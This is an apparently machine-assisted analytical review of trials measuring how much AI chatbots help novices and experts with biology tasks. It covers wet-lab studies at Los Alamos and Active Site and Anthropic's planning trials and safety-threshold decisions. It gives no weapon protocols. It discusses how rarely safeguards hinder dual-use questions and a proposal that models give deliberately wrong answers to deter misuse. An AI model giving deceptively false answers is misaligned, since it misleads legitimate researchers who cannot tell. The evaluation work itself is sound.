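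Weaker models and unclear prompts probably lowered novices' scores on the molecular biology questions, in addition to bad second-guessing. Suppose that novices' own answers were right 5% of the time. For second-guessing alone to explain why they scored 25% when the best model scored 49%, they would have had to replace more than half of that model's answers with their own. That seems unlikely, since 80.5% of novices asked a model directly for an answer at least once.

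On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured questions. The evidence for this is thin, because only one participant answered each of the 18 questions. The novices got five right, and the best model's score is equivalent to about four.

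It is also unclear what kind of help mattered most. Participants most often named explanations of concepts (35%) and finding information (25%) as the most useful, and only 12% named error detection. The statistical analysis, however, suggests that help with errors was important, as AI increased the correction of major errors by an estimated 37 percentage points (interval 6 to 67). That estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw counts, in which 10% of participants without AI and 17% of those with it corrected a major error at least once. The participants' answers fit the Long-Form Virology result better than the estimate does.

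The gap means the trial probably underestimates what the same models could do for a user who is better at eliciting answers from them. Uplift could therefore rise without any new model, as people learn which systems to trust and how to question them. On written questions, the model's score when working alone is a useful guide, though not a strict limit, to how far novices could still improve. No such guide exists for physical work, because a chatbot cannot attempt it alone. Newer models have also scored higher, so novices could get better help from them.

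### What the 89.6% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations.

The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model read the participants' notes and marked whether they mentioned trouble with safety filters or refusals, so a participant who met a refusal but didn't write about it would count towards the figure. The suggested questions for the notes covered times when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not safeguards. The percentage also matches 69 out of 77, although there were only 57 participants, so it probably counts some people more than once.

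Most of the tasks were also unlikely to trigger the safeguards. *Novice Uplift?*, a Substack post drafted with the help of chatbots, argues that only Long-Form Virology was sensitive enough to do so. This slightly overstates the point, because the VCT and the pathogen test both cover dual-use methods. But the VCT's questions are not overtly hazardous, and a model that answers them may be behaving as its developer intended. When the researchers ran four models on Long-Form Virology without human users, two refused most or all of the requests. The study is good evidence that safeguards rarely interfere with this kind of practical biology question, but it is weak evidence of how they respond to an obvious attempt to build a weapon.

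Zhang and colleagues suggest that models might deter misuse better by giving plausible but wrong answers than by refusing, because users can recognise a refusal. The trial did not test this, and the approach would be risky in a dual-use field, where a vaccine researcher could receive the same false answer and have no reason to doubt it.

### Is 17% worth worrying about?

The main criticism in *Novice Uplift?* is that a large relative improvement on a low starting accuracy can still leave accuracy low. Someone who is right 17% of the time is not competent, however large the improvement.

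The difference in accuracy matters most for work with many steps. If a project needed five right answers in a row, each as hard as a VCT question, with no second chances, a novice with the control group's 5.1% accuracy would succeed about once in three million attempts. At the AI group's 27.7%, a novice would succeed about once in 600. AI would make success thousands of times more likely, but the novice would still almost always fail. Real projects do allow second chances, which would help both groups.

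A low score on these tests doesn't mean what it would on a school exam. If working virologists average 22% on the VCT, a novice's score of 28% doesn't by itself show that their knowledge is too poor to be useful, though they still lack the knowledge and skills the test doesn't cover.

The control group had ample time, which also makes the gain harder to dismiss. In a short trial, a chatbot might look useful only because it is faster than searching, and a patient attacker could make up the difference by working longer. Here, the control group's scores stayed mostly flat over time, while scores with AI rose on most task sets, so more time with a search engine would probably not have closed the gap. However, participants knew when they had no AI, and one complained of having to resort to Reddit. Because they could stop when they felt stuck, some may have given up on questions that a determined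 person would eventually have solved.

*Novice Uplift?* attributes the difference between this result and the small effects in earlier trials more to the generous time allowed than to better models. The control group's flat scores suggest that longer tasks reveal more uplift. But the models had also improved a great deal since GPT-4, and no trial has varied time and model separately.

A bigger limit on what the result means for misuse is that participants did no laboratory work. In the eight-week laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the two trials as complementary, since the computer-based trial measures knowledge and reasoning and the laboratory trial measures physical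 skill. It notes that neither covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of hands-on skill would then matter much less, and the gains on computer-based tasks would matter more.

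## Novices with AI in a real laboratory, 2025–2026

In the two most detailed public trials of AI in a wet lab, beginners did harmless laboratory work, some with chatbots and others with only the internet. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference between the groups in how many people finished. The first, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, had ten participants, far too few to show whether chatbots helped. The second, by the research non-profit Active Site, had 153, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

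### Ten employees at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of the laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Each had to insert a piece of DNA into laboratory bacteria, grow the bacteria and make them produce a protein, which is everyday work for a biologist. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

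Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis found the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. Even if ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least three of the four first-time finishers in its group about a quarter of the time.

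An expert also helped participants who got stuck, for instance with wording another prompt. This suited a pilot meant to work out how to run such a study, but it means some successes in either group may be due more to the expert than to ChatGPT or the web.

The researchers' observations of participants are more useful than the scores. While designing the study, they had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. Many found it distracting, and it often gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, although its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. That would probably be a weak safeguard, since manufacturers publish manuals, and it would frustrate new students and technicians.

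### Active Site's eight-week trial

Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half of the participants came from the biological sciences, so not all of these laboratory novices were new to biology.

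A computer assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in all) and earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus for finishing the study.

The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was also available for roughly the last two weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block hazardous biology questions, so those classifiers can't explain a poor result. The control group had search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. It could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four control participants admitted to using AI occasionally,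 but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring out tiny volumes of liquid. The next three were keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself unaided. The researchers call these three the core sequence because they model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The last task was measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so completing all five did not produce anything dangerous.

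Participants could try each task as often as they liked. They received a goal and the use of a fully equipped laboratory, but no procedure, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. This is much harder than a university practical, where an instructor has already made most of these choices, and it left plenty for the chatbots to help with.

The scoring was unusually careful. Two couriers collected the samples under coded labels and mixed the two groups' samples together before passing them on, so the scientists who tested them could not tell who had used AI. Participants also went by pseudonyms. Nearly all the pass marks were physical measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, so they depended less on a grader's opinion than scores for written plans do. After the trial, but before learning which participants were in which group, the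 researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold because the supplies they had handed out made the original mark too hard to reach.

### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had chosen this as their main outcome in advance.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
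| Keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not finishing. The risk ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

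The clearest sign that AI helped was in keeping cells alive. The success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with AI (interval roughly −2 to 29), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without, P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

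These results warrant caution because the researchers tested only for improvement, did not correct for testing several tasks, and left people who stopped attending out of the second comparison. The last problem is less worrying because equal numbers remained in each group.

The AI group's lead in virus production may come partly from its lead in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. Among those who did, about 26% with AI and 21% without it went on to produce the virus, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

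### Why so few finishers tell us so little

Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted in a survey that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group would complete the core tasks, or about 21 and nine people. The researchers had planned for higher rates, 40.4% and 18.8%, based on pilot simulations. At those rates, 150 participants would have given the trial 90% power to detect the difference.

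The real tasks proved far harder. Only five people in the control group finished, so at least 13 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, a success rate more than two and a half times the control group's. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

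The numbers are so small that two more finishers in the AI group would have reversed the result. The group's rate would have been 7.8% instead of 5.2%, and AI users would have done slightly better. The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to show whether AI helped, hurt or had no effect.

The trial's interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to 7 percentage points, so the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected is very unlikely for these models and these users. The forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that ratio lies inside the trial's interval. They were plainly wrong about how many beginners would finish, but the trial doesn't show whether they were wrong about how much AI would multiply a beginner's chance of finishing.

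Repeating the trial with the same tasks and the same low success rate would require about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Giving people more time or easier tasks would be cheaper. The researchers suggest larger pilots or longer trials.

### Signs of help along the way

Because the main result was so uninformative, the researchers decided after seeing the data to combine the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

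The same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw ratio was 0.79. Because only nine participants finished the sequence, the estimate depends heavily on the other results, where the AI group mostly did better. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different kinds of laboratory work. If it helps a lot with keeping cells alive but not at all with joining DNA, the average is inaccurate for both. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to beginners using 2025 AI models, and is a poor guide to what a later model or a more practised user could do.

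The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group did better than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of joining DNA. (The figure in Active Site's public summary is 16 of 17.) These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four. Using a second model that accounts for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

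AI therefore seems to have helped beginners get started, for example by letting them request their first materials sooner. Whether this matters for misuse depends on what stops people later. Someone with a year instead of eight weeks might turn an early lead into a finished product, but starting sooner helps little if everybody fails at the same last step.

Participants who had chatbots came to trust them less over the weeks, while the control group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. People who used the chatbots more did not do significantly better with cells, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

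### Hands or advice?

In the cloning task, participants joined pieces of DNA. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the trial's report classed 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people ended up with the right plasmids. These results at first suggested that 44 people had the right pieces but lacked the manual skill to join them.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that tells a different story. They read the participants' conversations with the chatbots and their laboratory notebooks. Many people whom the trial had classed as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt:

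| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Forty-eight people requested materials and failed. On the original count, four of them had made a wrong choice of materials and the other 44 failed at the bench. On the new count, 31 had chosen the wrong pieces or method, and 17 had a workable plan but still failed. The success rate at the bench among people who had made a sound choice was therefore 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count and 12 of 29 (41%) on the new one.

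The 41% probably overestimates how well the average participant would do with a good plan. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, which would also help at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that people with the wrong pieces might have failed anyway. If all 31 of those people had started with a correct plan and done as well as the 29, about 25 of the 77 participants would have succeeded, or 32% instead of 16%. If all 31 had still failed, the total would have stayed at 12, so the true figure is probably between 12 and 25.

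Counting only the last attempt could also mislead. A person might have used the right pieces, spoiled the reaction, concluded that the pieces were wrong and switched to others. Under the new count, that would be a planning failure, even though it started with a mistake in carrying out the reaction.

A wrong plan was not always the chatbot's fault alone. Choosing the pieces meant comparing DNA sequences, which a model can do only if the user supplies them and explains the goal. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did badly with poor prompts, which beginners often write. Still, this step was done entirely on a computer, where AI should have been strongest, so the failures there seriously weaken the claim that the trial proves only hands-on skill stood in the way.

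The new counts cover only the people with AI, so they can't show whether the chatbots' advice was worse than what the control group worked out alone. In the control group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at the same task.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that did the most damage in the trial, and that they depend less on a well-written prompt. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it rests on the models' answers, and the original trial surprised people because good answers on benchmarks did not lead to finished work. Better advice would remove one obstacle in one task. It would do less for the 17 people who had a workable plan and failed, unless the newer models are also better at finding out what went wrong. No wet-lab trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have been published.

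### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Some people took the trial to confirm that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't convey, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough yet.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), object to the term “tacit knowledge” because it lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They rank the skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them. Manual techniques such as measuring liquids take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is a poor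 safeguard.

American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are much weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret, because nearly all of those students had teachers, classmates and a working laboratory.

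Active Site's control group is better evidence, since its members had no teacher, only the internet. More than half of them kept human cells alive for several generations. The researchers had expected this to be difficult, because a mentor usually teaches beginners sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells. On this point, Jia and colleagues seem to be right. But fewer than one in five people in either group managed any of the three later tasks, and about one in 17 completed the whole core sequence. Even when people can learn each skill in a few weeks, a project that requires all of them is long and can fail at many points.

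The cloning reanalysis suggests that, at least in that task, judgement was a bigger problem than dexterity. Text can't convey the feel of a pipette, but beginners can acquire it by practice, with or without AI. Judgement about which materials to use, or why a reaction failed, takes much longer to learn, but an expert can often put it into words. Jia and colleagues call this "weak" tacit knowledge. Better models should lower the barrier if this is mostly what beginners lack, but they may help much less if the difficulty lies in failures that no one has written about.

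A third kind of knowledge is held by groups rather than individuals, and it is central to Ouagrham-Gormley's account of why state weapons programmes struggled. Neither trial tested it. Active Site's participants worked alone, but Active Site had already done much of the organising that an attacker would have to do first, by providing the laboratory, equipment and supplies and dividing the work into tasks.

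### The UK government's more worrying findings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew more alarming conclusions from its own laboratory work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), in late 2024 models first produced procedures that AISI judged accurate, and later work showed that people could carry out such procedures in a wet lab. AISI also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot wet-lab experiments.

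Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus from genetic material. It also reports that beginners in AISI's internal studies could complete difficult laboratory work with a language model's help.

These findings conflict with Active Site's less than the headlines suggest. The fivefold figure is for writing a procedure, which is closer to the computer-based tasks where AI has helped novices a great deal. It is also a ratio, so it could describe a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. Beginners could do difficult work with AI, but they might have succeeded without it, as some of Active Site's control group did on hard tasks. The paper on Active Site's trial describes earlier studies, including AISI's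 laboratory work, as small, short or both.

The troubleshooting result is harder to reconcile with the trial, where beginners did only a little better with AI. If models give better laboratory advice than experts do, they should have helped more. Most likely, beginners often couldn't describe their problems clearly enough, which would fit the chatbots' poor answers on the cloning task. It would also fit the fact that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often have shown a model what a beginner could not describe.

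### Running such trials again

In METR's essay, one of the people behind Active Site's trial reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That was reasonable for the models of mid-2025. It is less clear that the lower estimates are still justified, because the reanalysis traced many of the failures to mistakes that newer models reportedly avoid.

He proposes running a trial like this about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that companies use before each launch still mean what people think they mean. He argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such a project well, rather than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model costs little once researchers have recruited participants. His argument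 about money is less convincing if a trial needs 500 participants to detect a doubling, though a better choice of tasks could reduce that number.

The UK may provide some of the money and people for uplift trials. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. If it runs uplift trials, up to two-thirds of its funding could come from companies whose models it tests, which is a good reason for it to publish its methods and pass marks in advance.

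METR also warns in its essay that nobody knows whether trials overstate or understate what would happen outside them. A trial held soon after a model's launch could underestimate AI's contribution, because participants may be slow to learn how to use the model and outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. However, both groups probably had higher success rates than an isolated attacker would, because they had a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy.

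With twice-yearly trials, a model would also be in use for months before anyone measured its effect on laboratory work. The essay accepts this delay for models that a company can still restrict after release, provided that misuse in the meantime is unlikely. If the company cannot take back a release, the result would come too late. Even when it can restrict a model, the company needs working safeguards in place when a bad result arrives, because the filters for biological and chemical questions probably took teams of engineers months to build.

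## Anthropic's planning trials and the decisions they informed

Laboratory trials take too long for a company to run before every launch. Anthropic more often has people write plans or laboratory procedures, some with its model Claude and some with only the internet, and has specialists grade them. It publishes the scores in system cards, the reports that developers release about a model's tests and risks. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial in early 2024, so the comparison seems to cover only recent models.)

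Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, links capability thresholds to safeguards. In 2025 the company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 is for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic measures this help relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023, so small gains from one model to the next should still add up.

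Anthropic designs most of its tests to rule out a threshold. If a score is too high to do that, the company has to decide based on its other evidence.

### The trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic recruited participants through two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

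| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Claude Opus 4 raised the average score for participants' plans by 38 percentage points, but every participant still made critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to stop a plan from working.

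RAND had found no significant benefit from chatbots in a similar exercise in 2023. In its later post on biological risk, Anthropic presents its own result as an update because, it says, models had improved substantially since then. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but RAND's teams used chatbots that often refused to answer, so some of it may come from removing the safeguards.

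Anthropic said its threat analysis indicated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic was right not to rely on the exact figure. The card doesn't define its "±" values. If they are standard deviations (the spread between people), the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7 with nine people per group. If they are standard errors (the uncertainty of the average), the interval extends above 7. In either case, the true ratio could easily be higher than 2.8.

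A small change to the rubric could also have moved the ratio past the limit. If five of the 100 points were for easy steps that everyone got right, leaving them out would have raised the ratio to 2.9.

More basically, a rubric score isn't a probability of success. A limit on how many times likelier an attack becomes would make sense in a risk estimate, but a plan that scores 63% is not 2.5 times as likely to work as one that scores 25%, particularly if both contain a fatal mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are much weaker proxies for real situations, which also involve materials, practical skill and persistence. It used a similar limit anyway, to be conservative.

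### Activating ASL-3 without deciding that it was necessary

The planning trial was one of several tests, and the others gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that it attempted alone. Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as a sign of ASL-3 capability. The model also beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had the previous model. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far below the 27 that would have caused concern.

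Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon but still made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

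According to the same report, the trial score alone did not trigger the decision. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice in running them. The results for Claude Opus 4 then gave it a reason to go ahead. When the model launched, Anthropic was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3, and said it might return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if the model did not.

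The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Vetted researchers could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and tightened security to make the model harder for criminals and other non-state groups to steal.

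Such precaution makes sense when a test is noisy. If the stronger protections were unnecessary, Anthropic would have annoyed some legitimate users and spent money on computing, whereas leaving out necessary protections could have helped someone prepare an attack. Noise is more troubling when a company uses a test to justify weaker protections. Claude Sonnet 4 launched under ASL-2, partly because of its ratio of 1.70. If the "±" values are standard deviations, the interval is about 1.1 to 2.5, below the limit of 2.8. If they are standard errors, the trial rules out very little. The participants had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision.

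OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software. It treated the model as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its own safety framework and added the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI defined High as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Both companies added protections because they couldn't rule out a danger. Anthropic could cite a recent controlled trial, while Future of Life Institute listed none for OpenAI that month. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can act without an uplift trial, at least when it is choosing to be more careful.

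### Trials with doctoral-level biologists

By the end of 2025, ASL-3 protections were in place, and Anthropic's harder decision was whether a model needed ASL-4 protections. ASL-4 concerns help for people who already have expertise, so trials in which novices wrote plans couldn't settle this. Anthropic instead asked biologists with doctoral-level training to write a step-by-step procedure for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric.

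The Claude Opus 4.5 system card gives these results for three models. Anthropic compared each model with the control group from that model's trial. The control scores below are calculated from the published ratios.

| Model | Score with model | Implied control score | Ratio | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
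| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had committed to treating a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, as an important signal. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, and it would have reached 2 if the control group had averaged half a point less on a 100-point scale. Anthropic's account of the trial gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, but no trial of this kind could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

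The failure counts are more reassuring than the ratio, because Anthropic says that even one critical failure would probably make a procedure unworkable, and the biologists averaged almost six with the best model. That average was still much lower than with Sonnet 3.7. Some of the drop may be due to extra time, since participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial.

The extra time also shows how a ratio can hide progress. Between the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials, the gap between the two groups grew by half, from about 22 points to 33. The ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 because the control group also improved.

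Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer weighed all the evidence, so missing both signals did not decide the outcome, and reaching one would not have either. Claude Opus 4.5 also stayed below the limit on three of six computational biology tasks. However, one outside specialist judged some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, unlike those of earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign and kept the model at ASL-3.

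Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, did better on some measures. Its trials reportedly involved 33 experts, who scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7, which is lower than for Opus 4.5. But *RSP Evaluations*, a web summary of the system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5 (the Opus 4.5 system card gives 5.8). Nobody produced a complete procedure.

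Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than users of the earlier Opus 4.5, so differences of about one failure may be mostly chance. If the rubric still had 18 possible failures, Mythos Preview passed one of the two signals that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. By then, however, Anthropic had changed the framework it used to interpret them.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and stopped using AI Safety Levels as names for capability thresholds. Anthropic sets out the two new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the Mythos Preview card:

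| Threshold | Whom the model would significantly help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Make or obtain and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 |

CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 concerns a more capable attacker and a worse weapon, so a model can help experts a great deal with published methods without reaching it. This changes the meaning of the virology trial. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic used the trial as a test for ASL-4. The Mythos Preview trial used a virus that scientists had already reconstructed in published work, and Anthropic treated the better results as evidence about known weapons. That is reasonable, since following a published method is different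 from inventing a weapon. But it also means that a model could reach the level that earlier served as a warning for ASL-4 without bringing Anthropic any closer to declaring that CB-2 has been crossed.

Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview met CB-1. It applied the classifiers and access controls anyway, because it thought the model could give specific, usable information and might save even experts substantial time. With those protections in place, the decision depended less on whether the model met CB-1.

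For CB-2, Anthropic ran a different trial. Biology PhD graduates used the model to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and specialists judged whether the scenarios were feasible. Neither the participants nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings, but experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. The experts' results show that the standard was achievable; if nobody had been able to meet it, the participants' failure would have been little evidence about the model.

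Specialists who questioned Mythos Preview found it strong at bringing together published work but poor at separating feasible ideas from infeasible ones. It also tended to make plans too complicated. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2.

That conclusion depends on how Anthropic reads its own threshold. The company acknowledges that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" to such teams by making them more productive. Anthropic says it means a major change in what attackers can do, comparable to giving them continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it will probably revise the policy to make this clearer. The narrower reading is sensible, because a threshold that any good research assistant would cross is of little use. But a company has a great deal of freedom when it interprets a threshold while deciding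 whether its own model has crossed it.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible if the model helps with known weapons or with separate parts of the work. Still, the first statement uses almost the same words as the definition of CB-2, so the decision depends on how novel and how destructive the resulting weapon would be, which no trial can measure directly.

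Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, finding that it met CB-1 but not CB-2. Over 16 months, Anthropic had gone from being unable to rule out that a model had the known-weapons capability to accepting that one did. It has since announced a newer model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which has its own system card.

### Judging the developer's judgement

Anthropic's decisions depend more on opinion as its models become more capable. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely on trends and on reports from specialists and staff. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, similarly finds that Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level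 ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These may be the right things to test, but the tests are slow and hard for anyone else to repeat, and Anthropic published cards for three major models between late May and late July 2026.

Ho and Berg (2025) wrote the best-known critique of the 2025 practice, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They examined eight companies and found that outsiders mostly had to take the results on trust. Anthropic had reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, more than any of the others and in more detail, but it did not publish the rubric for the planning trial or explain where the limits of 2.8 and 5 came from.

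Ho and Berg noticed that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4, so no model could have reached the upper limit, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's card gives an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but doesn't define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached that limit either. If it means a score of 80%, a model could reach it with a ratio of 3.2.

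The lower limit has a similar flaw. If the control group had averaged 40%, no model could have exceeded a ratio of 2.5, so every model would have fallen in the acceptable range.

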